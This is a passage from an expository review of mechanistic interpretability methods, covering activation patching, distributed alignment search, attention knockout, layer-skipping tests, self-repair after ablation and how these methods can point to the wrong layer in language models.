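Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part that the MLP's output weights map to zero. Patching the entire MLP, which contains that direction, slightly increased the preference for the right name. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. In the residual stream, by contrast, the results barely depended on the part of the direction that the name mover heads don't read.

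Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that the third unit of the toy network, which everybody agrees is the right one, fails Makelov and colleagues' own test. Part of its direction lies among the combinations of hidden units that don't affect the output. Removing this disconnected part leaves only 20% of the effect, so a swap from 1 to 5 gives 1.8. A large drop after the removal therefore isn't enough to show that a direction is wrong.

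Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would call a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, and argue that several components often contribute to the same task, so three components that each shifted the model's preference as much as this direction did would together reverse it.

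Makelov and colleagues also found directions in the MLPs of the larger GPT-2 XL that changed the answers to factual questions, and low accuracy can't explain this result. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts, so it may only produce one particular answer. This is a good objection to the factual experiment, but it doesn't apply to the one about names, where Makelov and colleagues tested on new names and sentence templates.

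The two groups disagree more about terminology than about practice. Neither would conclude from these results that the layer-8 MLP carries the order of the names, and both find that information in the residual stream. Everything earlier layers contribute at a position passes through the residual stream there, so no parallel route at that position can bypass a patch to the stream. Wu and colleagues also used learned swaps to find where the information enters. Interchange accuracy was about 11% on the stream entering layer 8, 48% on that layer's attention output and 69% on the stream leaving the layer. This fits the earlier finding that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 bring the information to the last column.

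It can also be hard to tell whether a pathway is idle. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied neurons that carry a model's verdict on whether a statement is true, and swapped their activations by varying amounts. For 68 of 81 directions in later layers, the contribution to the verdict changed roughly in proportion to the size of the swap. Many of these directions had worked against the verdict or had no effect on it in normal runs. An effect that appears only after a swap may therefore come from a connection that already existed.

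### Maps that fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search uses rotations, so it relies on each value having its own set of directions. A model might store a value in a more complicated way, which a flexible nonlinear map could capture in place of the rotation. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with no limit on the map, almost any algorithm can be matched to almost any network that solves the task.

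If no two prompts produce the same activation, the activation identifies the prompt, and a flexible enough map can compute any value that the algorithm mentions, even if the network never does. After the swap, the map only has to produce an activation that leads to the predicted output, and the proof assumes that every layer has one for each possible output. The map can therefore do the computation itself, like the probe that adds 4 and 17, even though the experiment was supposed to be causal.

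Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice when they tested an algorithm for the task about John and Mary on the Pythia models. Nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on models with random, untrained weights. Linear maps came close only in a fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's progress at the task during training.

The choice of map can also change the apparent timing of a computation. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, linear swaps worked much worse in the third layer than in the first, as Geiger and colleagues had found. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. A researcher using only linear swaps might conclude that the network had finished with the two comparisons by the third layer, but nonlinear swaps show almost no change between layers.

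Linear swaps may also learn part of the task themselves. Sutter and colleagues found that these swaps sometimes gave the predicted answer more often than the model solved the original task. Geiger and colleagues had found that even rotations could manipulate a random network if its hidden layer was far larger than its input. It is therefore useful to try the method on a random network as a control, and to test it on values that never appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their nonlinear map failed. They know of no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be, and recommend linear maps where there is independent reason to think that the value is stored linearly.

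### A carry that researchers could read but not swap

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) applied these methods to an intermediate value in addition, the carry. In 34 + 52, the units don't carry, and the answer is 86. If a swap makes the model act as though they did, it should answer 96. Dalton chose pairs of problems in which changing the carry should alter just one digit of the answer, and counted a swap as successful only if the whole answer matched the prediction.

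Linear probes could read the carries in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, with similar accuracy across layers, but pushing the activations along the probes' directions didn't control the carry. Boundless Distributed Alignment Search did little better. On 64 pairs it hadn't trained on, it produced the predicted answer for one pair (1.6%) in an early version of the model and eight pairs (12.5%) in the final version. On another 64 pairs, Dalton replaced whole activations at layer 27 for the eight tokens just before the model worked out the relevant digit, but this never produced the predicted answer.

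The last result can't be due to a badly chosen subspace at those tokens, because Dalton replaced everything there. But replacing everything also copies over other information from the source problem, which could spoil the rest of the answer. The patch at layer 27 would also fail if the model uses the carry at an earlier layer or can get it again from another position.

Dalton gives several possible explanations for this result. The carry may be spread over several places, or the model may store it nonlinearly. The swaps may have been in the wrong locations, or the training may have failed to find a subspace that exists. The model may also add numbers without carrying as the school method does, in which case there would be no single value to swap. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, and the same methods might still work with other settings.

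## How do experiments establish the order of steps?

To claim that a model finds "spider" before "8", researchers have to compare measurements from different layers and often different columns. Probes give one layer number and patches give others, but these numbers measure different things, so sorting them from lowest to highest doesn't give the order of the model's steps.

### What each layer number means

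Replacing "webs" with "honey" in the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that makes webs is" changes the bridge entity from spider to bee and the answer from 8 to 6.

If a probe first decodes "spider" from the activations at the token "webs" in layer 9, the value is available to that probe by that layer, but the model may compute it earlier or later.

To find when later columns stop using information from the "webs" column, the researcher copies the residual stream above "honey" into that column, one layer at a time. A patch after layer 10 can reach the other columns only through attention in layer 11 and above, so if it changes the answer, some of those layers still read from the "webs" column. The last layer at which a patch changes the answer shows when this reading stops.

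Patches above "is" fail in the lowest layers because the vector there doesn't yet depend on the changed word. They work only once the information has arrived and, as *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) points out, no later layer brings in conflicting information from the unpatched columns. If attention copies from the "webs" column between layers 12 and 15, a patch above "is" after layer 12 may fail because later layers still copy "webs". The first layer at which patches work therefore marks the end of the transfer, which may have started several layers lower.

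### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. In a model with 32 layers, a researcher finds the following:

| Measurement | Layers |
|---|---|
| A probe reads "spider" above "webs" | From 9 |
| Patches above "webs" change the answer from 8 to 6 | Up to 14 |
| Patches above "is" change the answer from 8 to 6 | From 15 |
| A lens reads "8" above "is" | From 20 |

Both sets of patches indicate that the transfer ends in layer 15, when the "is" column receives the last of the information it needs. A patch in the "webs" column after layer 14 is in time for attention in layer 15, but a patch after layer 15 is too late. The transfer ends five layers before the lens can read "8" in the "is" column. If the probe also passed its controls, the "webs" column held enough information to identify the spider six layers before the transfer ended.

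These results fit more than one order of steps. The model may have found the spider by layer 9, sent it to the "is" column in layer 15, and looked up its legs between layers 16 and 20. But the words "number of legs" come before "webs", so the model could instead have worked out 8 in the "webs" column by layer 14 and sent that in layer 15, even though the lens might not show "8" above "is" until layer 20. The model may also go straight from "legs" and "webs" to 8, computing "spider" along the way but not using it. The patches can't rule out either alternative, because they moved the clue along with everything else in the column.

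To decide between these possibilities, the researcher can replace only the "spider" part of the stream with "bee", in each column and after each layer, and then replace the "8" part with "6" in the same way. If the model transfers the animal from "webs" to "is" and then looks up the number of legs, swapping the animal above "webs" should change the answer from about layer 9 to layer 14, and swapping it above "is" should change the answer from layer 15 until the model has looked up the number. Swapping the number should have no effect above "webs", and should start to change the answer above "is" at about the layer where swapping the animal no longer does. If the model looks up the number before the transfer, swapping the animal above "webs" should stop changing the answer before layer 14, and swapping the number in that column should start to change it.

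Researchers can also combine an edit with a reading. After swapping the animal at layer 12, they can check whether the lens now reads "6" at the token "is" in layer 20. If it does, the later value depends on the earlier one, which two separate readings can't show.

Copying the whole stream at "is" from a prompt about the bee's color would be a poor substitute, because the copied vector would also contain the request for a color. The model would then probably name a color whether or not it had already computed one by that layer.

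### Blocking one position from reading another

Patching shows which cells hold the information. To find out when it moves, researchers can block the attention between two positions and check whether the model's answer gets worse. Geva, Bastings and colleagues introduced this method, attention knockout, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023).

An attention head gives each pair of positions a score and turns the scores into weights with a softmax. To stop position r from reading position c, the researcher adds minus infinity to their score:

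```
weights for r = softmax( scores for r + M ),   with M(r, c) = −∞
```

The weight on c becomes zero, and the other weights grow so that they still add up to one. Blocking a single layer may do little, because the information can cross in the layer before or after. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked every head in a window of neighbouring layers. The window covered nine of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers and five of GPT-J's 28. They moved it up through the model and recorded how much the probability of the answer fell.

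The experiment used about 1,200 prompts for each model, all of which the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", with the answer "Apple". Blocking the last position from reading the subject, here "Beats Music", lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%, with the largest drop in the middle-to-upper layers. Blocking it from reading the other words, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the drop in lower layers. The order was the same whether the subject or the relation came first in the sentence, so it doesn't simply follow word order.

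They then looked at what the subject's column contains by the time attention at the last position retrieves information from it. They applied the logit lens to the subject's last token, took the 50 highest-scoring words, and measured what share appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. That share rose through the layers to nearly half. For "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top words included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs to zero in this column cut the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%.

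Finally, they applied the lens to what each attention layer adds to the last position. In 68% of prompts, at least one attention layer added a vector whose top word was the model's answer, compared with 31% for MLP layers. In the subject's own column, the same word ranked about 1,000th on average, so attention seems to select one fact from the many that the column holds. In 30% of the cases where attention added the answer in GPT-2 XL, and 39% in GPT-J, they found a head whose weights directly map the subject to the answer.

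In this account, a model recalls a single fact in three stages. First, early MLPs add facts about the subject to the column of the subject's last token. Next, information about the relation reaches the prompt's last position. Attention in higher layers then uses the relation to pick the right fact from the subject's column.

The evidence that the first stage comes before the third is fairly strong. When Geva and colleagues gave the higher attention layers an earlier version of the subject's vectors, the share of prompts in which attention extracted the answer fell by up to half. The evidence for the middle stage is less direct. The knockout shows that information from the relation's words reaches the last position before information from the subject does. Blocking the relation's words also reduced extraction from 68% of prompts to about 32%. This fits the idea that attention needs the relation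 to pick a fact, but the test doesn't show what the words contributed.

A knockout can also miss a transfer if the information has already crossed in a layer below the window or travels through a third position. The windows also make the timing less precise. With a nine-layer window, a drop centred on layer 30 could come from any layer between 26 and 34. And because blocking changes the computation itself, some of the damage may be unrelated to the particular connection. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) controls for this by blocking other kinds of connections in the same layers.

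### How general is the three-stage account?

*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) found a similar late drop in Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, which are not transformers. Blocking the last position's access to the subject in late-intermediate layers clearly lowered the probability of the right answer.

The role of early MLPs seems to vary more between models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), Choe, Cho and colleagues repeated Meng and colleagues' causal tracing on 17 models, with 100 facts for each. In the GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP outputs at the subject's last token had a large effect. In Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention mattered more.

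When Choe and colleagues restored the subject's vector but kept early attention outputs at their corrupted values, the Qwen models lost little of the benefit of restoring it. Setting those outputs to zero across five layers did more damage. To explain the difference, they conclude that the milder intervention had failed to suppress attention. So the facts may reach the subject's column by different routes in different models, even if the last position reads from that column at a similar stage.

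Patching experiments on a newer model show the same movement from the subject to the last position. Zhang and McCoy gave OLMo-2-13B the prompt "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "actor". They patched in activations from the same prompt with "linguist" in place of "actor". The effective patches were at the changed subject's position in early layers and at the last position in later layers.

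This task doesn't need an intermediate result, because the model only has to copy a word that is already in the prompt. The shift from one column to the other is therefore evidence of a transfer, but it doesn't show how many steps the model carried out before or after the transfer.

If early MLPs supply most of the facts about a subject, as the account of single-fact recall suggests, a model may have difficulty answering questions that need two facts. The bridge entity, which links the two facts, may be found in a layer too high for those MLPs to add facts about it. Researchers have tested this by copying the bridge entity's representation from a high layer back into a lower one, a method called back-patching.

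### Skipping layers and erasing positions

Even if information moves in the expected order, the higher layers may not do anything new with it. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models for this. Most of their main results come from running the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on ten randomly chosen school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset.

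They first measured how much later layers depend on a given layer s. They ran the model normally, then ran it again with layer s skipped, so that the residual stream passed through it unchanged. If Δ_l is what layer l adds to the stream in the normal run and Δ'_l is what it adds in the second run, the effect is

```
effect of s on l = ‖ Δ_l − Δ'_l ‖ / ‖ Δ_l ‖,   for l > s
```

An effect of 0 means that layer l adds the same vector whether or not layer s ran. The value for each pair of layers is the largest effect at any token of any prompt.

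Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed what many later layers added. Skipping one in the second half changed later layers' contributions much less, although it altered the model's predictions about as much as skipping an early layer did. They also skipped a layer only up to a chosen token and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the second half made almost no difference to those later tokens, apart from a few layers near the top. The logit lens's predictions also started to resemble the final output around the halfway point. The researchers concluded that the second half mostly refines the prediction of the next token and doesn't produce results for later use.

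Another test, residual erasure, measures up to which layer the model depends on the information at each position. It replaces the residual stream at one position and layer with an average vector from GSM8K and records the largest change in the model's predictions for the answer. If a model solved a sum step by step, it should depend on the numbers for later steps up to higher layers than the numbers for earlier steps. But in an arithmetic example on Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens mattered about equally until the middle of the model. The pattern was less clear for a question that required two facts, though erasing information in the second half of the model again had little effect.

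They then compared easier and harder questions using a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect e_l on later tokens:

```
depth score = Σ l · e_l / Σ e_l
```

If higher layers mattered more for harder questions, the score should rise with difficulty. The experiment used five difficulty levels of MATH (a set of competition problems) and questions from MQuAKE that need different numbers of facts, with 20 random examples at each level. The score didn't rise with difficulty or with the number of facts in any of the Llama or Qwen models.

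Researchers trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B model, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. The larger model seems to spread similar work over more layers, and the researchers found no sign that it performs new kinds of computation.

### Does the second half only refine the prediction?

The evidence for this claim is good, at least for Llama. Taking the largest effect was cautious, because even a single token that relied on a late layer would have shown up. With ten problems, the experiment could have missed a rare computation, but not one the model uses routinely on school mathematics.

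Qwen 3 32B is an exception. Its lower layers seemed to collect information largely independently, and the model started to combine it across positions only at around layer 40. A single layer then moved most of this information to later tokens. The layer at which transformers start to combine information therefore varies between models.

In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) support the view that many layers do similar work. In Pythia-410M, the middle layers rotated the residual stream by similar small angles for 99.6% of tokens in ordinary web text. They argue that most layers act like a group of estimators whose errors partly cancel. But a result about most tokens is weak evidence about the few where a model has to chain two facts.

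Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured the dependence between layers more directly. Let g_i(h) and g_j(h) be what layers i and j add when they receive the vector h. The effect of layer i on layer j is

```
g_j( h + g_i(h) ) − g_j(h)
```

If layer j would add the same vector without layer i, it computes its update independently of that layer. In seven fully trained models, removing a neighbouring layer changed layer j's update by an average of 52% to 80% of the update's size, up from 30% to 43% at the start of training or at the earliest available checkpoint. In groups of up to six layers, deleting the part of the update that appears only when the whole group is present always harmed the model's predictions more than deleting a random vector of the same size.

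Trained layers therefore don't just make independent refinements. This is compatible with Csordás and colleagues' findings, since Kim and Lim's figures are averages over the whole depth of the model. In Pythia-410M, the strongest interactions were in the early interior layers. One layer can also depend on another without using an intermediate result, such as "spider", that the other produced.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

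The claim that harder problems don't use more depth is weaker. Twenty examples per difficulty level can reveal a large shift but may miss a small one, and taking the maximum effect across tokens can hide a difference. Suppose layer 60 has an effect of 0.8 on 1 token in 100 for easy problems and on 20 in 100 for hard ones. The maximum is 0.8 in both cases, although the average effect is 20 times as large for the hard problems.

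A weighted average can also hide a change in which layers matter. If layers 10 to 20 matter equally for an easy problem and layers 5 to 25 matter equally for a hard one, the depth score is 15 for both.

The score has another gap because it counts only effects on later tokens. Suppose the invented 32-layer model looks up how many legs a spider has at the token "is", just before it answers. That step affects the answer immediately, so the score would mostly miss it, even though the experiment was meant to find late steps like this.

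A harder problem may not make a model use more layers for any one token. If the model writes out its working, it may just need more tokens. And if it can't answer a question that needs four facts, it may not carry out the extra steps at all.

Even if a model uses the same depth for easy and hard problems, it may still compute intermediate results. The first half of an 80-layer model has 40 layers, enough for several steps in sequence. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't explain how models solve harder problems without using more depth. The results are evidence against one form of step-by-step computation, in which problems with more steps use higher layers.

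Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated the analysis on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, comparing everyday reasoning, school mathematics and competition mathematics. They looked for the layer at which a model stops erasing features from the residual stream and starts strengthening them. In the 32B model, which has 64 layers, this was layer 43 for everyday reasoning and layer 46 for both kinds of mathematics. Versions trained to write out long chains of reasoning didn't use more depth either.

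But their measures can be erratic, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. For one 1.5B model, a measure based on the logit lens gave layers 20, 1 and 24 on the three datasets. The datasets also differ in many ways besides the number of steps they require.

Curth and colleagues used a more controlled task to avoid these problems. Their prompts were short family stories. In one, Michael's son John has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model has to name Elizabeth's relation to Michael, which is "daughter". The model had to combine two to ten relationships in each story, and the answer was always a single token, so the model couldn't write out any steps.

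In several of the larger models, including Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, correct answers began to appear in the logit lens several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference, but they also did badly on the task. The researchers then changed one relationship in a story and patched the original activations back in. In longer stories, information about the changed relationship generally left that relationship's column at a lower layer. It also began to reach the last position earlier on average, though not in a second set of stories with more varied relationships.

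So some models seem to use more layers for longer stories partly by starting sooner, which the depth score could easily miss. The evidence is limited because Curth and colleagues used at most 30 stories per setting for patching and included stories the model answered wrongly, as long as the change altered its answer.

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), Gupta, Yeung and colleagues also argue that depth use depends on the task. In Pythia-6.9B, they copied the vector at the answer position from a sentiment question into a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with A, B, C or D when they patched an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a late one. This is good evidence that the model settles on the type of answer partway through, but it doesn't show that a question with more steps takes more layers. Gupta and colleagues also found that the first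 token of a multi-token answer becomes readable in later layers than the following tokens. However, they used the tuned lens, which can itself predict an answer before the model has computed it.

Training can make transformers use more depth for harder problems. When Curth and colleagues retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the family stories, correct answers to longer stories became readable in later layers, especially in the larger models. Similarly, when Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic, later steps of a calculation used higher layers. But when they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of arithmetic, the change was marginal and affected only the last one or two tokens before the answer.

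## When do these methods point to the wrong layer?

In the worked example, each measurement changed at a clear layer, and the layers were consistent with one another. Experiments on real models can point just as clearly to a layer that is weak evidence of where the model normally computes the value. The model may have several ways to compute the same value, the intervention may change how the model computes it, or the patch may copy something other than what the researcher intended.

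### One fact, several routes

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the layers that a model needs to recall a fact about an entity. One of their prompts was "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German". They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each on 2,000 such prompts that the model answered correctly.

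They first tested when the model no longer needs to process the entity's tokens. They copied the residual stream above "Angela Merkel" after a given layer into all the higher layers at the same positions, and checked whether the answer was still "German". The earliest layer that passed this test averaged 4.6 in Llama, which has 32 layers, and 8.0 in Qwen, which has 36.

They then looked for layers below that point that the model could skip. They fed the output of each layer they kept straight into the next one they kept. They gave the skipped layers activations from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English, so anything later positions read from those layers would be wrong. Starting from the embeddings, they skipped as many layers as they could without losing "German", then repeated this from the layer they had reached.

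The resulting paths averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the embedding as a step. In Qwen, 78.6% of the paths skipped at least one layer, compared with only 33.1% in Llama. Most of Llama's paths were therefore unbroken runs of layers, so the claim that retrieval is non-contiguous depends mainly on the Qwen results.

When Hochman and colleagues continued the search into higher layers, they found a different working path for 80.1% of Llama's prompts and 82.7% of Qwen's. These paths ended nine or ten layers later on average. For about a third of the prompts, joining the start of the first path to the end of the second also worked.

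The phrase "the layer where the fact is retrieved" is therefore misleading, because several layers have to process the entity, and the last of them depends on which path the model takes. Even the finished representation is often not enough to produce the right answer. When the researchers supplied it to the higher layers but gave all the lower ones Bill Gates's activations, Llama still answered correctly in 55% of cases and Qwen in 44%. In the other cases, the model also needed earlier versions of the entity's representation. "Retrieved by layer 5" can therefore mean only that the entity's tokens need no further processing after layer 5 in this test.

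The alternative paths show what a model can do when researchers block its usual path. Hochman and colleagues don't know whether models use these alternatives in normal runs. The depth of the paths depends on the test. Llama's alternative paths ended at layer 13.9 on average when the skipped layers received Bill Gates's activations, and at layer 17.7 when they received a copy of the Merkel representation.

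The wording of a prompt can also change which layer these methods point to. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) used causal tracing to find where a model recalls that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The method gave layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". These are only a few examples, but they are a good reason to test several paraphrases before linking a fact to a layer.

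### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

If a model stores a fact in a particular layer, editing that layer should be a good way to change the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They used ROME, an editing method from Meng and colleagues that changes the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a chosen false answer. For each fact, they compared the causal tracing effect at a layer with how well an edit there worked.

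At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These figures partly reflect how well ROME works at almost every layer. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. Most of the 94.7% probably comes from failed edits in the last layer. Hase and colleagues also tried an edit that resembles causal tracing more closely, in which the new weights must restore the right answer after noise has corrupted the subject. Tracing predicted the success of this edit to some extent, but the choice of layer still predicted it much better.

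Since an edit works at almost any layer, success at one layer is poor evidence that the model stores the fact in that layer. An edit at layer 6 changes the input to every later layer, so it can override information those layers would have added. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit can succeed by changing any necessary step in processing the entity.

*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up work on more models that also found that the choice of editing layer predicts editing success better than tracing does. But the mismatch doesn't appear in every model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. Across layers, tracing scores and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked over a much wider range of layers. In both models, two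 other localization methods agreed closely with causal tracing.

### When later layers make up for a missing one

Many experiments use ablation, which removes a component by replacing its output with zero, an average, or its output on an unrelated prompt. Suppose layer 10 normally supplies "spider", but layer 20 can supply it when layer 10 fails. The model then still answers 8 when only layer 10 is ablated. If ablating both layers changes the answer, a researcher may conclude that layer 20 normally supplies "spider", although it does so only when layer 10 is ablated.

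Wang and colleagues had found that when they removed the name mover heads from GPT-2 small, backup heads copied the right name instead. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. They ablated one attention layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts and measured how much each later layer directly added to the logit of the model's original answer.

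Later attention layers provided some of the compensation by contributing more than before. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, provided the rest by lowering it less. At middle layers, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads develop because of dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without it.

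Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this work to single attention heads and ordinary text. They measured self-repair as

```
self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect
```

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Models of several families and sizes showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it was larger than the head's direct effect, so removing the head raised the right token's logit.

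Part of it doesn't involve any backup component. Before the output step, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, S. Ablating a head often makes the stream smaller, and dividing by a smaller number, S′, raises everything that remains:

```
change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect
```

As an invented example, suppose the logit is 15, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and the same head has a direct effect of 0.5. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so rescaling alone accounts for nearly all of the 0.3 in repair. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism may explain about 30% of self-repair.

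### Finding backups by removing two things

Researchers can't find a dormant backup by ablating one component at a time, because removing it from an intact model changes nothing. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, therefore measure each candidate twice. Let S now stand for a set of components already known to matter. The score for a candidate u is

```
score(u) = effect of removing u after removing S
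           − effect of removing u from the intact model
```

They tested this on the task about John and Mary. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The new score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time. The best score based on the intact model alone, a version of attribution patching, did so 67% of the time, and chance is 50%. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups, so the result depended on which heads were removed.

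To check whether the highest-scoring heads do the repairing, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the top eight candidates at their original outputs. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads. The evidence from other tasks is weaker. The score agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also needs a known set S to start from, so it can only complete a partial account of a computation.

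Patching has a related problem. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the measured effect of patching one component also includes its interactions with others. These interactions made some heads in the same GPT-2 circuit look unimportant and others look more important than they were. The problem generalizes the earlier point about components that need both of two inputs or only one. Changing the estimator or patching larger units doesn't fully solve the problem, because each remedy fails in predictable cases.

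### How large is an ablation?

In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues argued that much apparent self-repair isn't a reaction to damage at all. In their experiments on whether a model judges a statement true or false, one or two "core" neurons carried over half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues put every ablation of such a neuron on one scale, which they call the dose. Let a be the neuron's activation on the statement, a′ its activation on a matched statement with the opposite verdict, m the midpoint between them, and v the value that the researcher sets:

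```
dose = 2 (m − v) / (a′ − a)
```

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps in the opposite value. Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 for the true statement and 2 for the false one. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of 2 × (4 − 0) / (2 − 6) = −2, which goes well beyond a full swap. Setting it to 4, the midpoint, would remove only the difference. Replacing the activation with an average or a value from a random prompt also gives a different dose for each pair of statements.

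The roughly proportional responses that Ahmad and colleagues found in later layers held at new doses. Lines fitted to three doses predicted two others fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Most of the slopes were negative, so a direction supported the verdict more as the core's signal weakened. They call these directions counterweights. An ablation could make counterweights look like backups just by reducing the signal they normally oppose.

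They also tested the GPT-2 heads that Wang and colleagues had studied. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, and all seven were counterweights. Gong and colleagues describe similar changes as dormant backups becoming active. A single ablation can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that changes gradually, because it tests only one strength of intervention.

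The straight lines are good evidence that the components tested change gradually. But the main experiments covered one task with a one-word answer, the researchers chose most of the directions for their connection to words such as "true" and "false", and the response levelled off at doses beyond −1. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. Researchers comparing layers should measure several doses at each one, since a larger effect at layer 20 than at layer 10 may only mean that the ablation at layer 20 was larger.

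### Values that last for one layer

Layers also counteract each other when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream across about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, these additions pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two additions are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. Additions from layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's addition, the next layer's correction changed to match.

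They suggest that a layer adds several candidate features and the next one removes those that don't fit. If so, finding "spider" in the output of layer 12 doesn't show that it is still present after layer 13, so a claim about timing should be based on readings that persist over several layers. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers and especially common at numbers and dates, which makes it relevant to arithmetic. It was absent in GPT-2, the model used for many of the classic patching results.

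### Activations that the model never produces

A patch can combine two normal activations into an abnormal one. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a hypothetical model whose natural activations all lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. Combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside that range at a distance of 1.41. The researchers also found that three common methods, including the learned swaps of distributed alignment search, produced activations measurably different from natural ones in real models.

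A patched activation that differs from natural ones does no harm if later layers ignore the difference. But it can also activate an otherwise inactive pathway, so that the patch produces the predicted answer at a layer that normally plays no part in the computation. Grant and colleagues propose training learned swaps with a penalty that keeps the patched activations close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty made the activations more natural without making the swaps less accurate.

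It seems sensible to check how far a patched activation is from natural ones. For Gemma 3, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* reports that patched vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and lengths within about 10% of theirs. The same interventions caused similar shifts at the next position but had much less effect there on the model's stated confidence. This comparison is good evidence that the effect didn't come from general disruption, but it can't rule out a hidden pathway at the position with the larger effect.

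Distance from natural activations is, by itself, a poor test of whether a patch works in the normal way. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and the researchers could switch them off to see which successful patches depended on them. On a task that required "he" or "she", patches that succeeded through a planted pathway were typically closer to natural activations, by two common measures of distance, than patches that worked in the normal way.

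Liu and Chen instead hold neurons in the layers after the patch within the ranges they have in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measure how much of the model's preference disappears. This worked well when the planted pathway pushed neurons outside those ranges, but it was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual.

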